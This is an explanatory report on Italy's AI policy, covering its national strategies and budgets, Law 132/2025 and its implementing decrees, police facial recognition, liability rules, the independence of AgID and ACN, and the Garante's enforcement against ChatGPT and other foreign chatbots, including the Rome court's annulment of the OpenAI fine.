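# Italy's AI policy: the national AI law, the data protection authority's cases and G7 diplomacy

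## Italy's AI strategies, public money and authorities since 2018

Italian policy on artificial intelligence (AI) dates from 2018, when a government agency published a White Paper on the use of AI in public services. Since then the government has issued two national strategies, parliament has passed a general law on AI (Law 132/2025), and the data protection authority has acted against foreign AI companies, most famously by stopping ChatGPT in 2023. The law made Italy the first member state of the European Union (EU) with a comprehensive national framework for AI, according to *AI Watch*, a survey of AI rules by the law firm White & Case. Most of the binding rules and much of the money still come from the EU.

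### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. An organisation that processes such data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a contract. It must tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and answer requests to see, correct or delete them. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company operates in several member states, the "one-stop shop" rule lets the authority in the country of its main EU establishment lead on cross-border cases. For an AI company, the GDPR covers personal data both in the text it trains on and in what its users type.

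The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI for uses that the Act lists as dangerous to safety or rights, such as hiring or credit scoring. These providers must manage risks, check training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that their systems comply before selling them, in some cases through an outside certifier. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is a machine, and makers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) have separate documentation and copyright duties. Each member state must name a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the certifiers, and a market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems in use or on sale and can impose penalties.

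Both texts are regulations, and under the EU treaties a regulation is binding in full and applies directly in every member state. Italy's parliament does not have to turn it into national law first, as it must with a directive, and Italian courts set aside national rules that conflict with it. A national legislature can still name the authorities, set penalties where the regulation asks for them, and legislate on matters the regulation does not cover. Italy's parliament accepted this limit in Article 3 of Law 132/2025, in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which rules out any duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

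### Who enforces them

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) enforces the GDPR in Italy. It is independent of the government. Each chamber of parliament elects two of the Garante's four members, and EU law forbids ministers to give them instructions. The competition and consumer protection authority, AGCM, is also independent. The presidents of the two chambers appoint its members, and it can act against AI companies for unfair commercial practices, such as misleading claims about a chatbot.

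The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) have much closer ties to ministers. AgID, created in 2012, steers the digitisation of public administration under the supervision of the Prime Minister or a delegated minister. ACN dates from 2021, and the Prime Minister appoints and can dismiss its director general. Article 20 of Law 132/2025 made AgID the notifying authority and ACN the main market surveillance authority under the AI Act, a disputed choice because both are government agencies. The Bank of Italy and the financial market and insurance supervisors oversee AI in finance, and the Garante keeps all its existing powers.

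### Three documents and their budgets

A national AI strategy sets out a government's aims and planned measures. It creates no rights that a company or citizen could enforce in court, and it provides no money. Article 81 of the Italian constitution requires a law that brings new spending to provide the means to pay for it, so a strategy depends on other laws for its funds. The budget therefore shows more reliably than the list of measures what each Italian strategy committed the state to do.

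AgID's White Paper, *Artificial Intelligence at the service of the citizen* (2018), dealt with public administration. A task force at the agency wrote it after consulting hundreds of public and private bodies. The consultation closed on 12 March 2018, and the task force presented the text nine days later. AgID (2018) described it as the first Italian document with recommendations and guidelines on the proper use of AI in public offices. It remains unclear how much funding it had and how many offices followed its advice. Barbara Caputo and Juan Carlos De Martin, whom AgID lists on the White Paper's coordination board, both joined the group that worked on the next strategy. AgID also continued to write guidance of this kind. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2024–2026 plan for public-sector computing contains guidance for offices on introducing AI.

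In 2020 the Ministry of Economic Development published proposals for an AI strategy covering the whole economy. The Italian Government drew on them for its *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021). The ministries for research and for economic development wrote the programme with the minister for digital transition, helped by a nine-member working group. It described Italy as having good researchers but a small AI market. Private spending on AI was €300 million in 2020, about 3% of the European total, while Italy accounted for roughly 12% of European GDP.

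The Programme contained 24 policies: five on skills, eight on research and eleven on applications in business and government. They included more doctoral places, a "hub and spoke" network of research centres, tax credits or vouchers for firms that hire science graduates, and a shared dataset of Italian documents for training language models. When the Programme appeared, the national doctorate already had €16 million for 200 scholarships, half from the research ministry and half from the participating universities and research bodies. The research network was later set up as the FAIR partnership. It is hard to say what happened to most of the other policies. The Italian Government announced a permanent working group to monitor progress, but in July 2023, when the Programme still had a year and a half to run, ministers decided to revise it. The strategy that replaced it explains that generative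 AI had changed the field, but does not record which of the 24 policies ministries had carried out.

That replacement came from a committee of experts, which a decree of October 2023 attached to Alessio Butti, the undersecretary in charge of AI in the Prime Minister's office. The committee had 13 members by the count in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, and AgID (2024) describes how the agency provided its secretariat. The result, AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, appeared in July 2024 with 27 actions. Among other things, the committee proposed:

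- a national register of datasets and AI models, to which every publicly funded project would have to contribute;
- competitive funding for Italian foundation models, mainly for uses such as health and public administration;
- local "facilitators" to help small firms adopt AI, and buying guidelines for public offices;
- AI teaching in every university degree course, including those outside the sciences.

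The committee proposed a fund to pay for these measures and a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence, under the direct control of the Prime Minister's office, to run it. It did not say how large the fund should be, although it cited Germany's announcement of €500 million in 2024 alone for 150 new professorships. The committee chose to monitor only whether the actions achieved their aims. It left out costs, arguing that assessing them would require value judgements outside the strategy's scope. The monitoring chapter also refers to a numerical target for each action, but the action sheets contain only descriptions.

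The OECD confirms that the strategy has no central budget. Individual projects get money through separate channels, much of it from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. The OECD's account includes Transition 5.0, a €6.3 billion plan of business incentives that sets aside €4.41 billion over two years for digital innovation. This covers robotics, connected devices and blockchain as well as AI, so only part of it is AI spending. Economists at the Bank of Italy are sceptical of such broad support. Their paper *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) recommends a coherent strategy over loosely targeted subsidies. The strategy would help firms adopt AI, support specialised suppliers, and invest in legal certainty, data sharing and easier access to computing centres.

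Parts of the 2024–2026 strategy went ahead. For example, the education ministry planned a trial of AI assistants in 15 schools across four regions from the 2024/25 school year. The committee's plans for new institutions were less successful. It had wanted the Foundation to handle coordination and monitoring, but Law 132/2025 gives this work to the Prime Minister's digital department, with AgID's help. The committee had also insisted that the AI supervisor be separate from and independent of ACN, but fourteen months later parliament gave ACN the job.

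### What exists

Italy's strongest asset is Leonardo, a supercomputer at the Cineca research centre in Bologna. It opened in 2022, can perform over 250 million billion calculations a second (250 petaflops) and ranked ninth in the world in November 2024. According to the OECD, it contributed to the development of Mistral 7B, a widely used open model from France. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is putting €28 million into an upgrade for AI work. In December 2024 it also selected IT4LIA, a Bologna-based "AI Factory" that offers computing time and technical help to firms and researchers. The infrastructure actions in the national strategy concern the data register and network capacity, and none of the strategy's 27 actions funds a supercomputer.

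Developers have used Leonardo to train several Italian-language models. Sapienza University of Rome made Minerva with FAIR and Cineca, the company Almawave made Velvet, and iGenius (now Domyn) made Italia. These models are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Velvet's larger version, for example, has 14 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Minerva's first versions came out in April 2024, three months before the committee's call to fund such models, so the strategy can hardly have prompted its development.

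FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) received €114.5 million from the recovery fund and links 14 universities, four national research institutes and several large companies. About 780 researchers take part, and further calls for proposals brought in 53 more universities and 86 companies. The national doctorate joins 61 universities and research bodies in five courses and admitted about 150 students in each of its first three years. The AI laboratory of CINI, the universities' computing consortium, is a network with no single site that had 1,167 members in 2020 and connects FAIR to more than 50 research centres.

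The end of the recovery money is a weak point, since EU rules allow no payments from the fund after December 2026. In 2024 the committee warned that ordinary research budgets would probably not sustain the existing set-up, and that people on temporary contracts, trained at public expense, would leave. It asked for an extraordinary hiring plan and at least 40 doctoral scholarships a year in each of the five courses. The third intake of the doctorate had already relied mainly on recovery money.

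### The €1 billion and the overdue strategy

The only large sum in Law 132/2025 is in Article 23, which authorises investment of up to €1 billion in companies that work on AI, cybersecurity and the technologies behind them, including quantum computing and telecommunications. A public fund buys shares or similar instruments (equity or quasi-equity) and takes part in the company's gains and losses. Small and medium-sized firms with operations in Italy can receive investment at any stage from first experiments to expansion. Larger firms qualify if they have the potential to become national technology champions.

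The billion is a ceiling, and it comes from an existing venture capital fund that parliament set up in the budget law for 2019. CDP Venture Capital, a state-backed fund manager, invests the money. AI start-ups compete for it with telecoms and cybersecurity firms, and the article sets no minimum share for AI and no deadline for investing the money. ACN has seats on the funds' governing bodies, so it will have a say in financing companies whose AI systems it may later inspect.

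Elsewhere, the law provides little new money. Public offices that adopt AI must use their existing staff and money, and the same applies to a planned AI platform for the health service and a new observatory on AI at work. However, the foreign ministry gets €300,000 a year for 2025 and 2026 to test AI in its services to citizens and businesses.

Article 19 gave the national strategy a basis in law. The Prime Minister's digital department drafts it in agreement with AgID and ACN, after consulting the ministers for industry, research and defence. A committee of ministers must approve a strategy at least every two years, and parliament receives monitoring results every year. Public money invested under Article 23 must be in line with the strategy. But Article 19 does not require a budget or costings, so a strategy could meet every condition and still leave its measures unfunded.

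By early December 2026 the government had not adopted a successor to the 2024–2026 strategy. Butti asked for an update in February, and a decree of 6 May from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), the Prime Minister's office, set up a new committee to prepare a strategy for 2026–2028. Gianluigi Greco, rector of the University of Calabria, coordinates the work, and the 13 members include Caputo, now as the defence ministry's nominee. The committee took office in June, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* reported. Its members are unpaid and bound by a duty of confidentiality. They have until 31 January 2027, though Butti can call them back after that date.

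Article 19 does not settle when the two-year period for a new strategy began, so it is unclear whether the government is already late. The period ended in the summer of 2026 if it began when the last strategy was published in July 2024, but it runs until October 2027 if it began when the law took effect in October 2025. Employment policy has moved faster. The steering committee of the observatory on AI at work has approved its own strategy for 2027–2029, according to Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026).

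## What Law 132/2025 adds to the EU AI Act, and who enforces it

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and justice minister Carlo Nordio presented the bill that became Law 132/2025 to the Senate on 20 May 2024, a day before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. The Senate passed it in March 2025, the Chamber of Deputies amended it in June, and the Senate held the final vote on 17 September. The law took effect on 10 October 2025, according to *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA* (2025), a client memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Some parts of the law apply directly. Others required the government to write detailed rules within a year, which it did in two legislative decrees, laws that ministers write within limits set by parliament. Decree 160/2026 covers policing, criminal offences and compensation, and Decree 179/2026 covers authorities, training and work.

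### New duties and Article 3(5)

Read literally, Article 3(5) bans only extra duties attached to AI systems and models themselves, such as testing or documentation, so parliament can still regulate the people who use AI in their work. Most of the law's sector-specific rules regulate those people.

| Rule in Law 132/2025 | Who must comply | What the law already required | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-14s need a parent's consent to use AI (Art. 4) | Not stated; in practice the service | Parental consent if a service relies on a child's consent to process data (GDPR) | Yes, for access itself |
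| Professionals must tell clients which AI they use and keep it in a supporting role (Art. 13) | Lawyers, accountants and other professionals | No equivalent | Yes |
| Patients have a right to know about the use of AI, and the doctor decides (Art. 7) | Doctors and health providers | Information and human oversight for high-risk systems (AI Act) | Partly: it covers all AI in healthcare |
| Judges alone interpret the law, weigh evidence and issue decisions (Art. 15) | Judges and prosecutors | Safeguards for AI that assists courts, as a high-risk use (AI Act) | Yes |
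| Employers must tell workers about AI (Art. 11) | Employers and firms that hire contractors | The same duty, in Italian law since 2022 | No |

The rule on children is the hardest to reconcile with Article 3(5). It does not specify who must collect the parent's consent, how a service should check a user's age or what the penalty is. A chatbot company would have to change its product to comply, which looks very much like a new duty for an AI system. A court could avoid the conflict by treating the rule as a restatement of the GDPR, which the rule's own article refers to, but the rule would then add almost nothing.

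The duty on professionals is clearer. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot must tell the client so in plain language, and the lawyer's own intellectual work must remain the main part of the service. The law sets no specific penalty for breaching this duty, so enforcement will probably depend on disciplinary bodies and claims by clients. FNOMCeO, the national federation of medical associations, gave early notice of the rule for doctors by sending the text of Article 7 to its local presidents in *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025). The justice ministry must authorise any testing or use of AI in the courts until the AI Act applies in full.

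Employment is a special case because Article 2(11) of the AI Act expressly allows member states to protect workers better than the Act does. Law 132/2025 makes little use of this freedom, but Decree 179/2026 makes more.

### Deceptive images, video and voices

The law also made it a crime, under Article 612-quater of the criminal code, to cause a person unjust harm by spreading, without their consent, images, video or voices of them falsified or altered with AI. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The material must be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine. The offence therefore does not cover fakes that are never shared, obvious caricatures or real photographs. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. They can act without one if, for example, the victim is legally incapable because of age or illness, or is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

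A case in Sassari, Sardinia, shows why parliament wanted a separate offence. Prosecutors accused a man of putting Meloni's face on pornographic videos and posting them on an American website in 2020, before she became Prime Minister. They charged him with defamation because Italy had no deepfake offence. Meloni sought €100,000 in damages, which she promised to a fund for women who had suffered violence. Article 612-quater cannot apply to the case, since criminal law is not retroactive, but it would cover similar conduct today if the videos could pass as genuine.

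The image scandals of August 2025 fit the offence less well. Meta closed "Mia Moglie" ("My Wife"), a Facebook group with about 32,000 members in which men shared intimate pictures of their partners. Days later the forum Phica shut down after women politicians, including Meloni, found pictures of themselves there with obscene comments. Users had doctored some of the pictures, but many were real. Spreading real sexually explicit images without consent has been a separate crime since 2019, so the new offence matters mainly for the fakes.

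The Garante sent prosecutors 65 crime reports in 2025, up from 16 in 2024, and 54 of the 2025 reports concerned sexually explicit images or videos shared without consent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. The figures do not separate AI fakes from real pictures.

*Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea, 2026) has since amended the AI Act to also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban also covers people who use AI to make the material. The Italian offence punishes those who spread it, and also covers non-sexual deception, such as a cloned voice.

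### Copyright

Article 25 limits copyright to works of human intellect. A work made with the help of AI qualifies if it results from the author's own intellectual effort, so a picture that a model produces from a one-line request probably does not qualify. Courts will have to decide how much human effort is enough.

On training data, Article 25 confirms that two copyright exceptions Italy had already adopted under a 2019 EU directive cover AI, including generative AI. The first lets research bodies and cultural institutions copy works they can lawfully access, to analyse them for scientific research. The second lets anyone else copy such works for analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. The law also makes it a criminal offence under the copyright law to copy text or data in breach of these exceptions, but the basic penalty is a fine of at most €2,065. A civil claim for damages is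 a much greater threat to a large AI company.

News publishers had hoped for more from Law 132/2025, which creates neither a register of training material nor a right to payment. The Commission on AI for Information, set up by the government in 2023 and chaired since January 2024 by the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti, recommended making the origin of content traceable and requiring transparency about the material used to train models. Decree 179/2026 strengthens developers' position by extending trade secret protection to components used in training algorithms, as Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* explains. Publishers must rely mainly on the AI Act, which requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

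### Police and facial recognition

The AI Act bans police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features. It allows exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in crimes listed in the Act. A member state that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law, which can be stricter than the Act.

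Italy had been cautious about facial recognition until then. In 2021 the Garante rejected SARI Real Time, a live facial recognition system for the police, because it lacked a legal basis and could have led to mass surveillance. Later that year parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places, and it then extended the moratorium to the end of 2025. The moratorium exempted prosecutors and courts, and the police could use such systems against crime if the Garante approved.

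Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, provides the missing legal basis. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, police may now use real-time biometric identification with judicial authorisation in cases that include locating suspects in crimes listed in EU law and searching for fugitives. The decree also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web, which the AI Act already banned.

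The most disputed rule applies to places and events with special public order needs, and allows images of visitors' faces to be linked to the identity data from their tickets. The police may run facial recognition only after someone has committed a crime, and the data are deleted automatically after seven days, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*.

In *AI Act all’italiana*, Padella (2026) attacked the draft for giving the police advanced tools without effective judicial control, in a country where he or she says illegal surveillance already goes unpunished. Criminal lawyers cited in Domani's *L’Ia all’italiana* object that the state now identifies a whole crowd in advance instead of searching for a particular suspect. Briotti (2026) reported in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* that interior minister Matteo Piantedosi had denied in June that the system would be a "Big Brother".

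The government amended the draft before approving it in August, after a warning from Brussels and a week of argument between two governing parties. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) lists checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive and a stronger role for the Garante. These partly address Padella's complaint. The lawyers' objection still applies, because the rule for events covers everyone who enters, and one person's crime can expose the whole crowd to a search.

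### Criminal and civil liability

Decree 160/2026 also added Article 437-bis to the criminal code. It punishes anyone who fails to adopt the technical safety or human oversight measures required for a high-risk system, if the failure endangers life or safety. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if it endangers state security. Unlawfully altering a high-risk system carries two to six years, and up to ten in the most serious cases. Companies can be liable as well as individuals. Whom the rule covers is not always clear. For example, Meta's *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act* (2026), a submission to parliament on the draft, leaves open whether the company is a provider or user of high-risk systems.

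For now the offence of omission may have little practical effect, because it depends on measures that the EU does not yet require. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, apply from 2 August 2028. Other parts of the AI Act still took effect in August 2026, including transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content (Fabi, 2026, *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*).

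The rules on compensation should matter sooner. People harmed by an AI system often cannot prove what went wrong inside it, since the company holds the evidence. They can now ask a judge to order access to technical documents, such as those on risk management and human oversight, and the judge can hold a refusal against the company. If a company has breached its duties, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage. Claimants can also sue in a court near their home and claim directly from the company's insurer.

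The European Commission proposed similar rules on evidence and causation for the whole EU in 2022, but the EU failed to agree on them and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The rules Italy has adopted are probably the law's most useful addition for ordinary people.

### The dispute over independence

Decree 179/2026 took effect on 23 October and confirms the roles of AgID and ACN. It has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). Law 132/2025 had already specified the powers ACN would receive as market surveillance authority, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale text. ACN can demand information from providers, inspect them remotely or on site without warning, and check trials of high-risk systems in real conditions. Fines follow the AI Act, with a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned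 practices. AgID and ACN also jointly run regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under supervision before they sell it.

Critics of this arrangement argue that both agencies are too close to ministers to be impartial when the government has an interest in the outcome. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Ministries and other public bodies use AI too, so ACN may have to investigate the government that controls it.

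The first premise is the weakest, because Article 70 describes how an authority must behave and does not forbid ministers to appoint or supervise its head. The GDPR is much more explicit, requiring "complete independence" and prohibiting outside instructions. The government relied on the narrower reading of Article 70 and on the two agencies' technical expertise. According to Briotti, government undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano also stressed in June 2026 that the decrees came out of constant dialogue with the EU.

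Article 74(8) gave the government much less choice. A data protection authority, or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence, must supervise high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for these purposes. In March 2024 the Garante told parliament and the government that it had the necessary independence and expertise, and in November the European Commission cited the requirement in an opinion on the bill. Parliament still gave the Garante no new role under the AI Act.

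Decree 179/2026 corrected this by giving the Garante supervision of the fields listed in Article 74(8) of the AI Act, a change that critics had sought and the Act's text supported. The wider dispute remains open because ACN still supervises AI in schools, public benefits and most hiring, where the state is often the user.

In two opinions issued in July 2026, the Garante also called for stronger safeguards on training, high-risk systems and police biometrics, according to Dosi's *AI Act, il Garante Privacy interviene sui decreti attuativi* (2026). The first opinion, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (Garante Privacy, 2026), dated 14 July, examined the draft on authorities and training. The August amendments moved closer to the Garante's position on police biometrics, but it is less clear how much it obtained on training.

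### Training and work

Decree 179/2026 provides €100 million for training teachers, according to Zazoom's *Il decreto sull'intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026). Law 132/2025 barred the decree from adding to public spending, so the money should come from existing budgets. Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026) reports that employers must assess the risks of AI at work and train their staff on those risks. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 relaxed EU law in this area by replacing the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

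The decree's main rule for employment is that AI cannot decide whom to hire, punish or dismiss, as Zazoom's *L'intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026) summarises it. But Domani describes the new rules as a green light for hiring algorithms, with loopholes for employers. Both accounts can be right if software may still rank candidates or recommend a dismissal and a person then makes the decision. The rule's effect will depend largely on how seriously courts expect that person to consider each case.

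### An example: an algorithm cuts off a rider

Suppose that a delivery platform's software finds that a rider has missed several booked shifts, and it closes the rider's account overnight.

Italian authorities had set limits on such systems well before Law 132/2025. On 31 December 2020 the Bologna labour court found that an algorithm Deliveroo had used to rank riders was indirectly discriminatory, because it treated all absences alike, whether a rider had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. Riders who missed booked sessions or cancelled late lost priority when choosing their next shifts. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions that had brought the case. The platform in the example would therefore have to consider why the rider missed the shifts.

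The Garante added procedural duties in its cases against Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery group Glovo. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million because the company had not properly explained its algorithm to riders or ensured that the results were accurate, and gave riders no effective way to reach a human and contest a decision. After a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022, Foodinho sent an automatic message closing his account for breach of contract. In the case that followed, the Garante fined the company €5 million in 2024 and ordered it to change such messages. Under these decisions, the rider in the example can already demand an explanation and a human review, but only after the software has acted.

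Decree 179/2026 requires human involvement at an earlier stage, because a person must make the decision to punish or dismiss an employee. According to NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull'uso illegittimo dell'AI*, employees can ask how much AI influenced a decision, and a sanction based on unlawful use of AI is void. These rules would help expose a manager who approved fifty closures in a minute without reading them.

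It is less certain that the decree protects riders who are formally self-employed, as many are. The EU directive on platform work may matter more for them, because it requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, whatever the worker's contract. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The rider can complain to the Garante now about the use of personal data. On 2 December 2027, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply to software that manages workers. ACN would become involved from then, because employment is not among the fields given to the Garante. Neither authority decides whether the dismissal is valid, so a rider who wants the job back would have to go to a labour court.

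## When the Garante can act against a foreign AI company

An urgent order and a fine are separate legal measures, and the Garante can impose either only if it has competence. News reports tend to call every step it takes against an AI company a "ban".

An urgent order stops or limits the processing of personal data while the Garante investigates whether the company broke the law. The Garante's president can issue one alone, before the company has replied, and it takes effect at once. A fine, which requires a finding that the company broke the law, takes much longer. The Garante must first set out the alleged violations and let the company respond in writing, and at a hearing if it asks for one. The company can then challenge the decision in court.

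Competence is an authority's legal power to decide a case. A court considers competence before examining what the company did, so an authority without it loses even if its findings are correct.

### The one-stop shop and its exceptions

Under the one-stop shop, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border processing, which includes any processing that substantially affects people in more than one member state. An establishment must be a real and lasting operation, so registering a company is not enough. The other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, settles disputes.

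Another authority can still act in three situations:

- the case concerns only an establishment in its own country, or substantially affects only people there;
- people's rights need urgent protection, in which case it can adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months;
- the lead authority decides not to handle the case.

A company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the GDPR's one-stop shop, which lets a company deal mainly with one lead authority. The GDPR still applies to it if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and each national authority can act on its own territory. Many authorities may therefore investigate such a company at once, which gives it a reason to open an office in an EU city such as Dublin.

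### ChatGPT, from the data breach to the fine

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It could also expose paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy who might be affected. The company fixed the bug the same day. On 23 March it notified the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), although its Irish subsidiary did not exist until the next day. It did not notify the Garante, which learned of the breach from the press.

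On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, for four reasons. OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, and it had no apparent legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and it did not check users' ages, although the minimum age was 13. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

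On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. Service resumed on 28 April, when OpenAI reported these changes:

- a privacy notice that explained training, with a link people could read before signing up;
- a form to object to the use of personal data for training or to ask for deletion;
- "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training, which lets a company use data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its own interest;
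- an age gate that turned away under-13s and asked older minors to confirm that a parent had agreed.

The age gate relied on whatever date of birth the user typed, so in September OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to check ages. False statements about people were harder to deal with. OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected them where it could and otherwise kept the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. Even so, the order achieved a lot in four weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

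The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged violations in January 2024, heard the company in April and decided on the fine on 2 November. The €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, had three parts:

| Violation found by the Garante | Amount |
|---|---|
| No proven legal basis for training, poor information to the public, no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign ordered in April 2023 | €5.68 million |
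| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach | €320,000 |

More than a third of the fine was therefore for how OpenAI ran a publicity campaign. The order required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante, but the company gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two dailies without doing so.

On training, the Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, not that training on public web pages is illegal. The company's first draft assessment dated from February 2023, and a later document was undated. OpenAI argued that it had released a research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service and started using it. The Garante answered that what counts is a company's decision to offer a service, and that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to the whole world.

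The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign, but OpenAI's court challenge automatically suspended that order. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's whole decision.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI had put forward ten grounds. The judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, examined only the first, which was competence. The argument has four premises:

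1. In cross-border cases, normally only the lead authority can impose a fine.
2. If a company creates its first EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to that country's authority. Only a final decision fixes competence for good. The judge took both points from an EDPB opinion of 2019.
3. Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024.
4. The Garante had made no final decision by then.

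The Garante therefore had to send the case to the Irish data protection authority and could not fine OpenAI nine months later. The judge accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the proceedings in January 2024.

The Garante replied that the 2019 opinion covered only infringements that were still going on when the establishment opened. It said it kept jurisdiction over those that had ended before 15 February 2024, because the one-stop shop did not apply to OpenAI when they took place. It had therefore kept the issues of the breach, the legal basis, the privacy notice and the age checks, and sent the question of false statements to Ireland.

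The judge gave several reasons for rejecting this. The opinion concerns "mainly" continuing infringements, so it is not limited to them. It is often hard to tell whether an infringement has ended, and a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which authority could bring the case. Several authorities could also handle parts of the same case. The Garante had invoked the principle that new law does not apply to past events, but only the facts had changed here, not the law. Finally, authorities in other countries had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

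The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which comes from a document that the judge acknowledged is not binding law. The practical reasons are persuasive, since a company should know which authority it must answer to. The point about "mainly" is weaker, because it shows that the opinion may cover finished infringements but not that the EDPB had considered them.

The court did not rule on the alleged violations, and no court has decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT or should have checked its users' ages. The judgment also did not annul the urgent order of March 2023, which the Garante issued when OpenAI had no EU establishment.

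### The appeal and the Irish authority

The court's reasons became public on 28 May 2026, and a week later the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the case if the judgment stands. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in its commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish DPC will take up the alleged violations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. The judgment would then leave no national authority, including Ireland's, with power over the case, and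 a company could escape a fine by opening an office in time. They suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to decide the question.

The EDPB opinion supports the law firm on one point, because it provides that transferred proceedings continue before the lead authority. But nobody has tested whether that allows a fine for conduct that ended earlier. By March 2026, only the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The DPC does not appear to have announced one since.

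The DPC has acted against other AI projects. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year. It also took X to the Irish High Court, and X then agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Both cases concerned current or planned processing. The DPC's record on collecting fines is weaker. PPC Land cites an estimate by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies.

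### Other AI cases

The same question, whether the company had an EU establishment when the Garante decided, explains most of its other cases.

| Case | EU establishment | Action by the Garante | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika (US) | None | Urgent order, February 2023; €5 million fine, April 2025 | Court challenge pending in May 2026 |
| Character.AI (US) | None at the time | €158,000 fine, July 2026 | Company had 120 days to report its changes |
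| DeepSeek (China) | None | Urgent order, January 2025 | In force in March 2026 |
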